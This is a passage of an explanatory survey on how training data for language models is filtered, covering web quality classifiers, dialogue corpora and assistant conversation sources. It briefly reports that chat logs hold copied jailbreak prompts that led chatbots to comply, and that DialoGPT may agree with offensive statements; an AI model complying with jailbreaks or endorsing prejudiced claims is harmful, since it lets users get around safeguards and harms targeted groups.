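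One explanation is that people copy good pages more often. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens drawn from a larger, already filtered corpus. When they removed duplicates before sampling, the models scored 28.5 on the knowledge test MMLU. When they sampled at random from the full corpus, so that pages with many copies were more likely to be included, the score was 42.2. But when they deliberately kept the copies together in the sample, the score was only 25.1. The number of copies is a useful sign of a good page, but training on all of them is wasteful. Ettinger and colleagues accordingly designed Olmo 3's duplicate removal so that any remaining repetition would be concentrated in the better text.

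### What the score measures

After these steps, most pipelines rank the remaining pages with a learned quality score. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual method. A developer picks a *reference set* of documents that seem good, takes an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier then scores every page in the corpus, and the developer keeps the top few percent. If the classifier were perfect, the score of a page x would be:

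score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of page x in the reference set, and p_web(x) is its probability on the web. A page nine times as likely in the reference set as on the web scores 0.9, and one equally likely in both scores 0.5. "Quality" therefore means that a page is more typical of the reference set than of the web. The formula has no term for accuracy, clarity or usefulness.

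FineWeb-Edu uses a variant without a reference set. Penedo and colleagues had a chat model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to rate with school pupils in mind, so that it would not simply favour technical papers. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb. Quality here means resemblance to pages that Llama 3 rated highly.

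### Comparisons with the model held fixed

Filtering by such a score improved results on two benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb model scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% and 57%.

Li and colleagues varied the reference set, each time keeping the top 10% of the same cleaned web pages and training a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

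| Reference set | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, linked pages and books (close to GPT-3's choice) | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The differences in the first column are substantial, but those on MMLU mean little because guessing alone would score 25. Wikipedia is probably better edited than Reddit, yet it made a worse reference set. The best-performing set consists of questions and requests with helpful answers, and the benchmarks are also largely questions. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to their best filtered web text lowered a smaller model's average from 31.1 to 29.9. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training pages.

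These gains came with worse predictions of informal text, which matters for conversation. Penedo and colleagues tested how well their models predicted text from different sources. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the one trained on plain FineWeb did better on Reddit, tweets in African American English and other informal text.

### Doubts about the score

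Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these gains come more from removing bad text than from finding pages that resemble the reference set, which is the usual explanation. They trained models of 350 million parameters on more and more strictly filtered text. Accuracy on science questions generally rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the reference set itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. This happens because the formula requires a high p_ref and a low p_web, so the filter rejects pages that look like the ordinary web, including those that resemble the sloppier documents in the reference set. The team also built a reference set large enough to train on. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web text filtered with that set as the reference reached 53.8%.

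They also proposed a test for whether a score measures quality. If one body of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does. This mostly held when they deliberately degraded text by scrambling the words in some documents. It did not hold for text ranked by a classifier, which suggests that the ranking reflects style and subject more than general cleanliness.

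*Organize the Web* (2025) provides further evidence for this. The researchers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. They then selected pages to match the mix of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter would have produced, without using its scores to pick individual pages. This kept up to 84% of the filter's benefit, which suggests that the educational score mostly changed the mix of topics and formats. The same method worked considerably worse for Li and colleagues' classifier, which must be detecting something else as well.

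One response is to admit that every filter has a target and to choose that target openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks. A model trained on the selected pages needed about half the computation to match one trained on Li and colleagues' corpus, but had somewhat narrower abilities. Selecting pages to match 39 other benchmarks gave more general ability. None of these benchmarks represents conversation, so a developer who wants a good conversational partner would need a target that does.

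Another response is to use several scores. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) took pages that had just missed the top grade in an Amazon corpus with 200 quality levels and kept only those that met further conditions. The most useful condition was that the content would not go out of date. Models trained on the filtered pages did 6.7% better on reasoning and 13.7% better on coding than models trained on the unfiltered top grade. Some filters had drawbacks. For example, removing everything tied to a particular place or culture slightly worsened results on MMLU, which includes questions on law and regional history.

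### How strict a filter should be

A strict filter leaves better text but less of it. Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens of clean web text, and the best tenth is 2 trillion. If the developer only has enough computation to train on 2 trillion tokens, the best tenth is the obvious choice. With enough computation for 20 trillion, the developer must either train on the best tenth ten times or use everything once.

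Fang and colleagues tested this choice at a smaller scale, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Ten passes over the best tenth of the text beat one pass over all of it, provided they strengthened *weight decay*, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and limits the damage from repetition. Fresh text of the same quality would have been better still, averaging 55.0 against 52.3 for the repeated text. The researchers expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than computation.

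*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports such a reversal. When the best 1% of the text amounted to only 26 million tokens, loosening the filter worked better than repeating it. When every quality level had the same number of tokens, better text always gave better results. The two experiments are consistent if the benefit of better text stays roughly constant while the harm from repeating it keeps growing.

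The right threshold therefore depends on the size of the training run. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued this for models trained on captioned images. Mizrahi and colleagues found the same for text, even when none of it was repeated. It was best to keep the top 3% for a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the top 30% for one of 10²³. Text is already scarce for the largest runs. Li and colleagues' filtered corpus contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion, including code and mathematics, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

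For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew 670 million tokens at random from raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version until further training stopped helping. The smallest models always did better with most of the filters than without filtering, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the best results. Larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

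This is the best evidence for the claim that training needs no selection, but it has limits. The computation required grows quickly with the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues project that filtering the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in Li and colleagues' collection would stop helping at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs. They also expect false statements to do lasting damage if frequent enough. In a small check against exam questions in four subjects, however, they found far more web pages supporting the right answer than contradicting it.

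Mohri and colleagues mainly scored models on how well they predicted text from three corpora, two filtered from the web and one written by a language model. The test therefore still depended on someone's judgment of what good text is. None of the corpora consists of conversations, and the experiments did not include post-training. A model that predicts web text very well may still give bad replies.

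### Whose writing counts as good

Filtering pages by their similarity to a reference set also favours the kinds of people who wrote that set. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter, using a reference set of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, but a filter applies it to billions of pages. A doubling of local house prices went with a rise of one percentage point in the score, and all the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

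Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the filter's score followed some other standard of good writing, which makes these differences harder to defend. News sites with poor records on accuracy scored as high as reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the question the candidate answered predicted the filter's score much better than the examiner's mark did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction.

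Dropping the filter would not make a corpus neutral, since some people publish far more on the web than others. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable and that no corpus suits every purpose. They ask developers to state their criteria, give reasons for their sources and run standard tests of whose writing a filter removes. Their own study shows that such tests are feasible, as does Penedo and colleagues' comparison of how well models predict different kinds of text. Each new filter needs its own test, because results for GPT-3's reference set may not hold for one made of Reddit explanations and chat instructions. Benchmark scores cannot replace these tests, since a filter can raise the average score while removing most of the text from some group of writers.

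### The neighbours exchange

GPT-3's filter would probably give the exchange about the foreign neighbours a low score because it is very short and contains "my" and "I", not because of the accusation. In the student articles, first- and second-person pronouns lowered the score by about five points, and each doubling in length raised it by about nine. A filter that used Reddit explanations as its reference set might score the exchange higher, also because of its style.

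If Speaker B had written "I disagree", the score would hardly change, because only one word would be different. If Speaker A had made the same accusation in a long, well-edited article, the score would probably be high. The classifier also scores the whole page, so B's reply gets no score of its own, and nothing in the method checks what B was agreeing with.

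## What makes a human exchange a good training example

A reply in a conversation is good or bad only in relation to what came before it. "Twenty-five" answers "How old are you?" but makes no sense after "What is your name?" Each training example in a *dialogue corpus* is therefore a reply together with its *context*, the turn or turns before it. A filter has to judge the two together, rather than score each text alone as a web filter does with pages.

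A single message can also have many good replies. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, illustrate this with the sentence "I would add Metropolis to the list." They give two French translations, which mean nearly the same thing, and six replies, which include praise for the film, a comment on its director and a question about whether it is based on a book. Researchers call this the *one-to-many problem*, and many blame it for the dullness of early chatbots.

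### Why training favours dull replies

Suppose "What are you doing?" appears 100 times in a corpus. Four people reply "I don't know", and the other 96 each say something different. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these proportions, so "I don't know" gets a probability of about 0.04 and each of the other replies about 0.01. A program that always picks the most probable reply will say "I don't know" every time.

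Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found this pattern in a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When they entered "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log probability of −0.79. "Twenty-five" scored −1.64, and "Five" and "Eight" scored slightly lower. These averages correspond to per-token probabilities of about 0.45 for the dull reply and 0.19 for "Twenty-five". The baseline models in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) gave the same reply, such as "I don't know", to about 30% of test messages.

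Wu and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the probability of a reply y to a message x into two parts, the choice of words and their order:

log p(y | x) = log p(words | x) + log p(order | words, x)

When the replies to a message vary widely, an informative word such as "director" occurs in only one of them, so the model does best by favouring common words that occur in several. The order of those words then depends mainly on grammar and hardly at all on the message. The derivation wrongly assumes that the words of a reply are independent of each other, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

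Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested this experimentally in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* by making translation more like conversation. They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and shuffled varying proportions of the German sentences, so that an English sentence no longer determined its partner. The model's translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones without shuffling, 96.6% with half the pairs shuffled, 92.6% with three-quarters and 74.0% with all of them. Their words also became more common and less varied. The same kind of model, trained on film dialogue, wrote replies 81.3% as long as the real ones. Uncertainty about the right output seems to shorten it, but it took very heavy shuffling to match the dialogue model, and shuffled sentences, unlike real replies, have no connection to their partners. Wei and colleagues accordingly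 call the one-to-many problem one possible cause.

### From reply trees to training pairs

Social media gave developers large numbers of conversations, with a record of who was replying to whom. A post and its comments form a tree, because each comment replies to one earlier message and can have several replies of its own. Suppose Ana writes a post, Ben and Cara reply to it, and Dev and Eve reply to Ben. Three paths lead from the post to a comment with no replies: Ana–Ben–Dev, Ana–Ben–Eve and Ana–Cara.

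In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used each such path as one training example for Microsoft's model of the same name. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Google's Meena on examples made from each reply and up to seven turns before it. Meena's method would turn Ana's tree into four examples: Ben's and Cara's replies, each with the post as context, and Dev's and Eve's, each with the post and Ben's comment.

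Both teams then removed examples by rule.

| | DialoGPT (2019) | Meena (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reddit, 2005 to 2017 | Public social media conversations |
| Length | Context and reply together over 200 words | Message under 2 or over 128 tokens |
| Links, markup and other non-prose | Web links, square brackets, replies with none of the 50 most common English words | Web links, messages under 70% letters, authors with "bot" in their name |
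| Repetition | Replies that repeat words three or more times | Messages that occur over 100 times or largely copy the message they answer |
| Dullness | Replies in which 90% of three-word runs occur over 1,000 times in the data | No separate rule |
| Offence | Blocklist of phrases, many forums left out | Commercial classifier |
| What remained | 147 million examples, 1.8 billion words | 867 million pairs, 40 billion words |

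The dullness rule affected only about 1% of DialoGPT's data. Meena's filter removed any message that broke a rule, along with every reply beneath it, so it also removed sensible answers to insults. Neither team reported results for a model trained without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped.

Simple rules still serve as a baseline for newer methods. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a filter that checks only the assistant's turns, discards conversations in which too many of them are short or repetitive, and ranks the rest.

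### Sensible and specific replies

Adiwardana and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the result. Paid raters decided whether a reply made sense in its context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. When somebody says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is also specific. The score averages the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

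The second question prevents a dull program from scoring well. The team built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's, but they found none of its replies specific. Its average across the two questions was therefore 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

In free conversation, people averaged 86% and Meena 79%. The older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot scored 56%, DialoGPT 48% and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce 31%. The last two figures may be too low because Google had to write its own program for generating DialoGPT's replies, and it tested a limited version of XiaoIce without resetting it between conversations.

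Versions of Meena with a lower loss on unseen conversations gave more sensible and more specific replies. Much of the dullness attributed to ordinary training comes from how a program picks a reply afterwards. In the example of 100 replies, a program that drew one at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, would choose "I don't know" only 4% of the time. Meena's program drew 20 replies this way and kept the most probable. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", it produced candidates about snorkelling and marine biology. A search for the most probable reply overall produced "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

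Li and colleagues had earlier changed the choice of reply in a different way, by penalising replies that are probable after any message:

score(reply) = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. A related method picks the reply from which a second model can best predict the original message, because a bland reply such as "I don't know" gives few clues to what somebody asked. With this method, judges found DialoGPT's reply more relevant than a real person's in 48% of comparisons and less relevant in 43%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes the judges did not know. If so, a reply is not a good training example just because a person wrote it.

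### Filtering by entropy

Instead of changing how the program chooses, a developer can remove dull replies from the training data. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, find them by measuring how many different messages a reply follows. *Entropy* measures unpredictability in bits. For a reply t, it is

H(t) = − Σ p(s | t) log₂ p(s | t), for every message s that t follows

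where p(s | t) is the share of t's appearances that come after s. Suppose "I don't know" follows eight different questions once each. Each share is 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so each question contributes 3/8 of a bit and the total is 3 bits. A reply that follows only one message has a share of 1, and since log₂ 1 is 0, its entropy is 0. The number of appearances matters less than how they are spread. A reply that follows one question seven times and another once also appears eight times, but its entropy is only 0.54 bits.

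The same formula can also measure the entropy of a message, based on how varied its replies are. "What did you do today?" has high entropy because people answer it in many ways. A developer can remove pairs with a high-entropy message, pairs with a high-entropy reply, or both kinds.

Csaky and colleagues tested the method mainly on DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 short everyday conversations in English. About 87% of the utterances had an entropy of 0. The researchers set the threshold at 1 bit, so a reply that followed three different messages once each exceeded it (1.58 bits). Filtering by reply removed 7% of the pairs. They also tried grouping similar sentences, so that "Hi Jack, how are you?" and "Hi Nancy, how are you?" would count as one, but the groups were too unreliable and exact matching worked better.

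Csaky and colleagues compared models on 17 automatic measures, such as the length of replies, the variety of words and the overlap with what a person had actually said. Filtering by reply improved 16 of them, and the average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words. The gains were smaller on film scripts and Twitter conversations. These measures are weak evidence, because on the Twitter data, replies picked at random from the training set beat the trained models on some of them. They left human evaluation for later.

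Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, trained models on DailyDialog with and without the filter, and asked people to rate the models' replies to 100 messages on a scale of 1 to 5. They also checked how often a model scored the real reply to a training message higher than "I don't know". They then repeated the comparison after a thorough search for better training settings, such as vocabulary size and the strength of the measures against memorisation.

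| Training | Fluency | Coherence | Interest | Real reply beats "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, standard settings | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 28.5% |
| Filtered data, standard settings | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 37.9% |
| All data, tuned settings | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 95.3% |
| Filtered data, tuned settings | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 89.2% |

Filtering the most generic replies out of the training data made the model's replies more interesting but less fluent and less coherent. Better training settings did far more than filtering to stop the model ranking "I don't know" above the real reply. With standard settings, a model trained on filtered data still ranked it higher most of the time. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a developer with a dull chatbot should look at the training settings before deleting data.

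### Filtering by connectivity and relatedness

In some corpora, many of the pairs are not exchanges at all. OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film and television subtitles, does not record who is speaking, so researchers treated each line as a reply to the one before, even across a change of scene. In *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) had five people rate each of 100 such pairs as dialogue. About half the ratings were favourable and a quarter clearly unfavourable.

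Their filter scores each pair in two ways. *Connectivity* measures whether the message and the reply contain phrases that typically go together, such as "where is" and "at", or "why" and "because". Akama and colleagues found 68,891 such phrase pairs with software built for machine translation. For a message x and a reply y, the score is

connectivity(x, y) = Σ max(a(f, e), 0) × |f|/|x| × |e|/|y|

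The sum runs over the known phrase pairs with f in the message and e in the reply. The term a(f, e) measures how much more often the two phrases occur together than chance would predict, and the vertical bars denote length in words. For example, the message "Where is he?" and the reply "At home" contain the pair "where is" and "at". These phrases make up two of the three words in the message and one of the two in the reply, so if their association is 0.3, they contribute 0.3 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.1. In a ten-word reply, the same pair would contribute only 0.02.

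*Relatedness* measures whether the two lines share a topic. A program uses the words in each line to turn it into a list of numbers (a vector). Lines about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The filter divides each of its two scores by that score's average over the corpus, so that both count equally, and then adds them.

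In a test on 200 pairs, the combined score had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Relatedness alone reached 0.30 and connectivity alone 0.20. As expected, entropy had almost no correlation with the ratings, because it measures something else.

Even this modest agreement was enough to improve the chatbot. Akama and colleagues trained one model on all 79.4 million pairs and another on the 40 million with the highest scores. People then rated both models' replies to 100 new messages.

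| Training data | Replies rated at least 3 out of 5 | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| All 79.4 million pairs | 62% | 127 |
| Half, by connectivity and relatedness | 85% | 345 |
| Half, by entropy of the message | 75% | 165 |
| Half, by entropy of the reply | 35% | 213 |

The last row is a harsh test of entropy filtering because it removes half the pairs, while Csaky and colleagues removed only about 7% of theirs. In a smaller Japanese corpus, where each filter removed only 10%, the share of acceptable replies rose from 61% to 66% with filtering by reply entropy and to 73% with filtering by connectivity and relatedness.

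Filtering the training data improved some of the English model's replies, but others were still dull. The model trained on unfiltered data answered "Because we want to keep him safe" with "I don't know what you're talking about", while the one trained on filtered data answered "We need to get him out of here." Both answered "Which is where exactly?" with "I don't know."

### Coherence, specificity and variety

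Developers want replies that fit their context, say something particular and differ from one another, but filtering for one of these qualities tends to damage another. Generic replies are coherent in almost any context, so removing them makes a model more interesting but also more likely to say something odd, as Khayrallah and Sedoc found. Wu and colleagues advise against keeping only one reply for each message, the most direct fix for the one-to-many problem, because the model would lose examples of how differently people can answer.

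Each filter also removes good exchanges. The last example in the table is a real one from Akama and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Filter | Exchange it would drop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT's rules | "Who wrote *Emma*?" "Jane Austen." | The reply has no very common word |
| Meena's rules | "What's the door code?" "4471." | The reply has no letters |
| Entropy | "I had a terrible day at work." "What happened?" | The reply follows many different messages |
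| Connectivity and relatedness | "What happened to your hand?" "Just a scratch." | The filter found no shared topic and little connection |

People gave the exchange about the scratch an average of 4.8 out of 5, because they know that hands get scratched. The filter often loses good pairs like this one. Of the 77 pairs in the test sample that people rated 4 or higher, 27 were in the half that it would discard. Akama and colleagues accepted these losses because they had tens of millions of pairs, but a developer with only a few thousand conversations could not.

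Removing "What happened?" is harder to justify, because a good listener might say it. In Google's tests of free conversation, people's replies were sensible 97% of the time but specific only 75% of the time. A corpus with every generic reply removed would therefore be unlike human conversation, and would give a model few examples of when a short, ordinary answer is right.

### What the filters make of "I agree"

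Most of these methods would remove Speaker B's reply in the neighbours exchange. Any large social media site contains "I agree" more than 100 times, so Meena's repetition rule would delete the reply. It also follows many different messages, so its entropy is high. In one of Csaky and colleagues' examples, the unfiltered model responded to a remark about a bridge over the Thames with "yes i agree", while the filtered model produced a question about how far away it was. The connectivity and relatedness score would probably be low too, because B's words share no topic with foreigners or thieves. DialoGPT's dullness rule might miss the reply, because the rule looks for three-word sequences and the reply has only two words.

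Like the web filters, these methods don't depend on what B was agreeing with. If B had instead written a long, original story about a foreigner who stole a bicycle, the reply would have an entropy of 0, share a topic with A's remark and count as both sensible and specific. The methods would favour keeping it, although it is worse than the two-word reply they remove. Zhang and colleagues also used a blocklist of offensive phrases, but still warned that DialoGPT might agree with unethical or offensive statements.

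## Which assistant conversations to train on

A model trained on forum threads learns to predict what somebody there would say next, and people on forums are not trying to behave like assistants. In the neighbours exchange, Speaker B wrote "I agree" because B agreed. The developer of an assistant wants a different reply, perhaps one that asks what happened and adds that being foreign is no evidence of theft. Web pages rarely contain that reply, so somebody has to write it or select it from many candidates.

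Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies, then had the contractors rank the model's own replies and used the rankings for reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results are for the whole process, so they don't show how much the written replies contributed.

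A "good" reply here is one that a particular group of people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the group was mostly their contractors and researchers.

### Training on one side of the conversation

In fine-tuning, developers usually count only the assistant's words towards the loss. In the notation used for next-token prediction, the formula in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available instruction data, becomes

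loss = − Σ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), for every position j

where wⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's turn and 0 if it belongs to the user's. In WildChat, a large collection of real chats, the average user message has 296 tokens and the average reply 441, so this rule removes about 40% of the tokens from the loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not training on the prompts. An assistant has to answer questions, not predict them, and a model trained on the prompts may memorise them.

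The rule is a convention, and other weights may work better. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tried 35 combinations of weights for the two speakers on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The usual weights never gave the best average score, and the best ones improved on them by about 6.6%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best weights using the same scores they report. A weight of zero on the user's words was still the best choice in over two-fifths of their 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on the prompt helped when the training replies were short, presumably because short replies leave few tokens to learn from.

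### Written demonstrations

Developers get assistant conversations from three main sources: people who write them for training, logs of real users, and other models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares several public collections. The last column gives the share of user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Conversations | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per reply | Flagged |
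|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 46,283 | 33 | 212 | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users testing chatbots | 1,000,000 | 70 | 216 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 1,039,785 | 296 | 441 | 6.05% |
| Alpaca | A model | 52,002 | 20 | 65 | 0.01% |

OpenAssistant is the best-known collection written by volunteers. More than 13,000 people built it one message at a time (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). A volunteer could write an opening prompt, continue a conversation as the user or the assistant, rate a message, or rank several replies to the same prompt. The resulting conversations form trees, like Reddit threads. Guidelines asked volunteers writing as the assistant to be polite, helpful, concise and friendly, to warn about dangerous activities instead of refusing whole categories of request, and to decline illegal or highly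 inappropriate requests.

A demonstration can teach conduct that is rare on forums, such as admitting the limits of an automated assistant. But volunteers often had to do research to write a good reply, while writing prompts was quick and popular. Of the 66,497 conversation trees they started, 52,159 still had only an opening prompt.

Demonstrations also reflect the people who write them. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey reached only people active on the project's chat server, so these figures may not represent all 13,000 contributors. A few very active volunteers wrote a large part of the collection, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that some people used automated tools to produce their answers.

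The team fine-tuned one base model, Falcon-40B, in two ways. The version trained only on the top-ranked OpenAssistant threads had a rating of 1,192 on a chat comparison, against 1,053 for the version also trained on other instruction datasets. But it did worse on OpenAI's set of task-based tests, scoring 0.26 against 0.44.

### Logs of real users

Logs contain the questions people really asked an assistant, which volunteers have to imagine. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations in 68 languages. About 41% had more than one exchange, so the collection includes many follow-up questions and changes of mind.

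These logs worked surprisingly well as training data without any cleaning. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on an early version of them, scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Meta's own chat version of the same model scored 6.26, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. But the users supplied only the questions. OpenAI's models wrote the replies, so the new model was learning to imitate them, and an OpenAI model also graded the result.

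A chat log contains the requests of whoever happened to use the service. Zhao and colleagues classified about 62% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations as creative writing or similar help, and under 7% as coding. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, reports that WildChat has a large cluster of requests for image-generation prompts and that LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster about chemistry. Ettinger and colleagues capped WildChat's share of Olmo 3's preference-tuning prompts at 35%, explaining in a footnote that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

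Users also try to make a chatbot misbehave. Zhao and colleagues found seven well-known *jailbreaks*, prompts that people copy from the internet to get around a model's restrictions. One appeared 274 times, and a classifier flagged the chatbot's reply in 71% of those cases. Training on such a conversation unchanged teaches the model to comply.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar problem for a different reason. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), its users knew they were talking to language models. They came to a public website to test and compare 25 of them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that many of their sessions open with hostile or explicit prompts. The quality of the answers probably varies a lot too, because the 25 models differ in ability.

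The quality of logs can also decline over time. WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes of traffic in the later part, much of which isn't conversation. A developer would have to remove that traffic before training on the larger version.

### Conversations written by models

Having a model write both sides of a conversation is far cheaper than paying people to do it. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual process into three steps. First, a program produces a seed, such as a topic, a document or a user's goal. A model then expands the seed into a conversation, and a filter discards badly worded or inconsistent conversations.

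*ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 prompts and generated more by showing a base model three to five of them at a time and having it write another. This produced 100 million prompts after duplicates were removed. Random sampling would mostly have selected common requests, so *ALMA* sorted the prompts into a million groups of similar ones and took at most one from each group per round of training.

Few public chats show an assistant calling other programs, for instance to search a database, so Ettinger and colleagues made their own examples for Olmo 3. They recorded about 29,000 with real tools, then used OpenAI models to generate 200,000 more, with the models writing the parts of the user, the tools and the assistant. The generated examples cover over 42,000 functions and the recorded ones cover 11, but the recorded ones more often need several steps to complete a request. The team also replaced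 older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in its collection with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Whether a good reply is worth training on depends on the model's earlier training and on how the developer uses the reply. In a separate test, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, then trained it further on replies from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model. Its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect that these replies, though good, were worse than those it had already trained on. When they instead paired the same replies with poor ones from a tiny model for preference tuning, the average rose to 72.9.

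### Are 1,000 examples enough?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by a group mostly from Meta, argued that developers needed far fewer conversations than they were collecting. It proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

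The researchers chose 1,000 training examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but replies in a consistent style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were under 1,200 characters, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They avoided ordinary Reddit replies because the most popular ones tend to be jokes.

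The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on these examples to make LIMA, then asked people to compare its replies to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 57% of cases and rated LIMA's at least as good in the other 43%. They rated LIMA at least as good as Bard in 58% of cases and OpenAI's older DaVinci003 in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

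In smaller tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to sixteenfold made no difference. All the extra examples came from Stack Exchange, though, so thousands of examples of another kind might still help.

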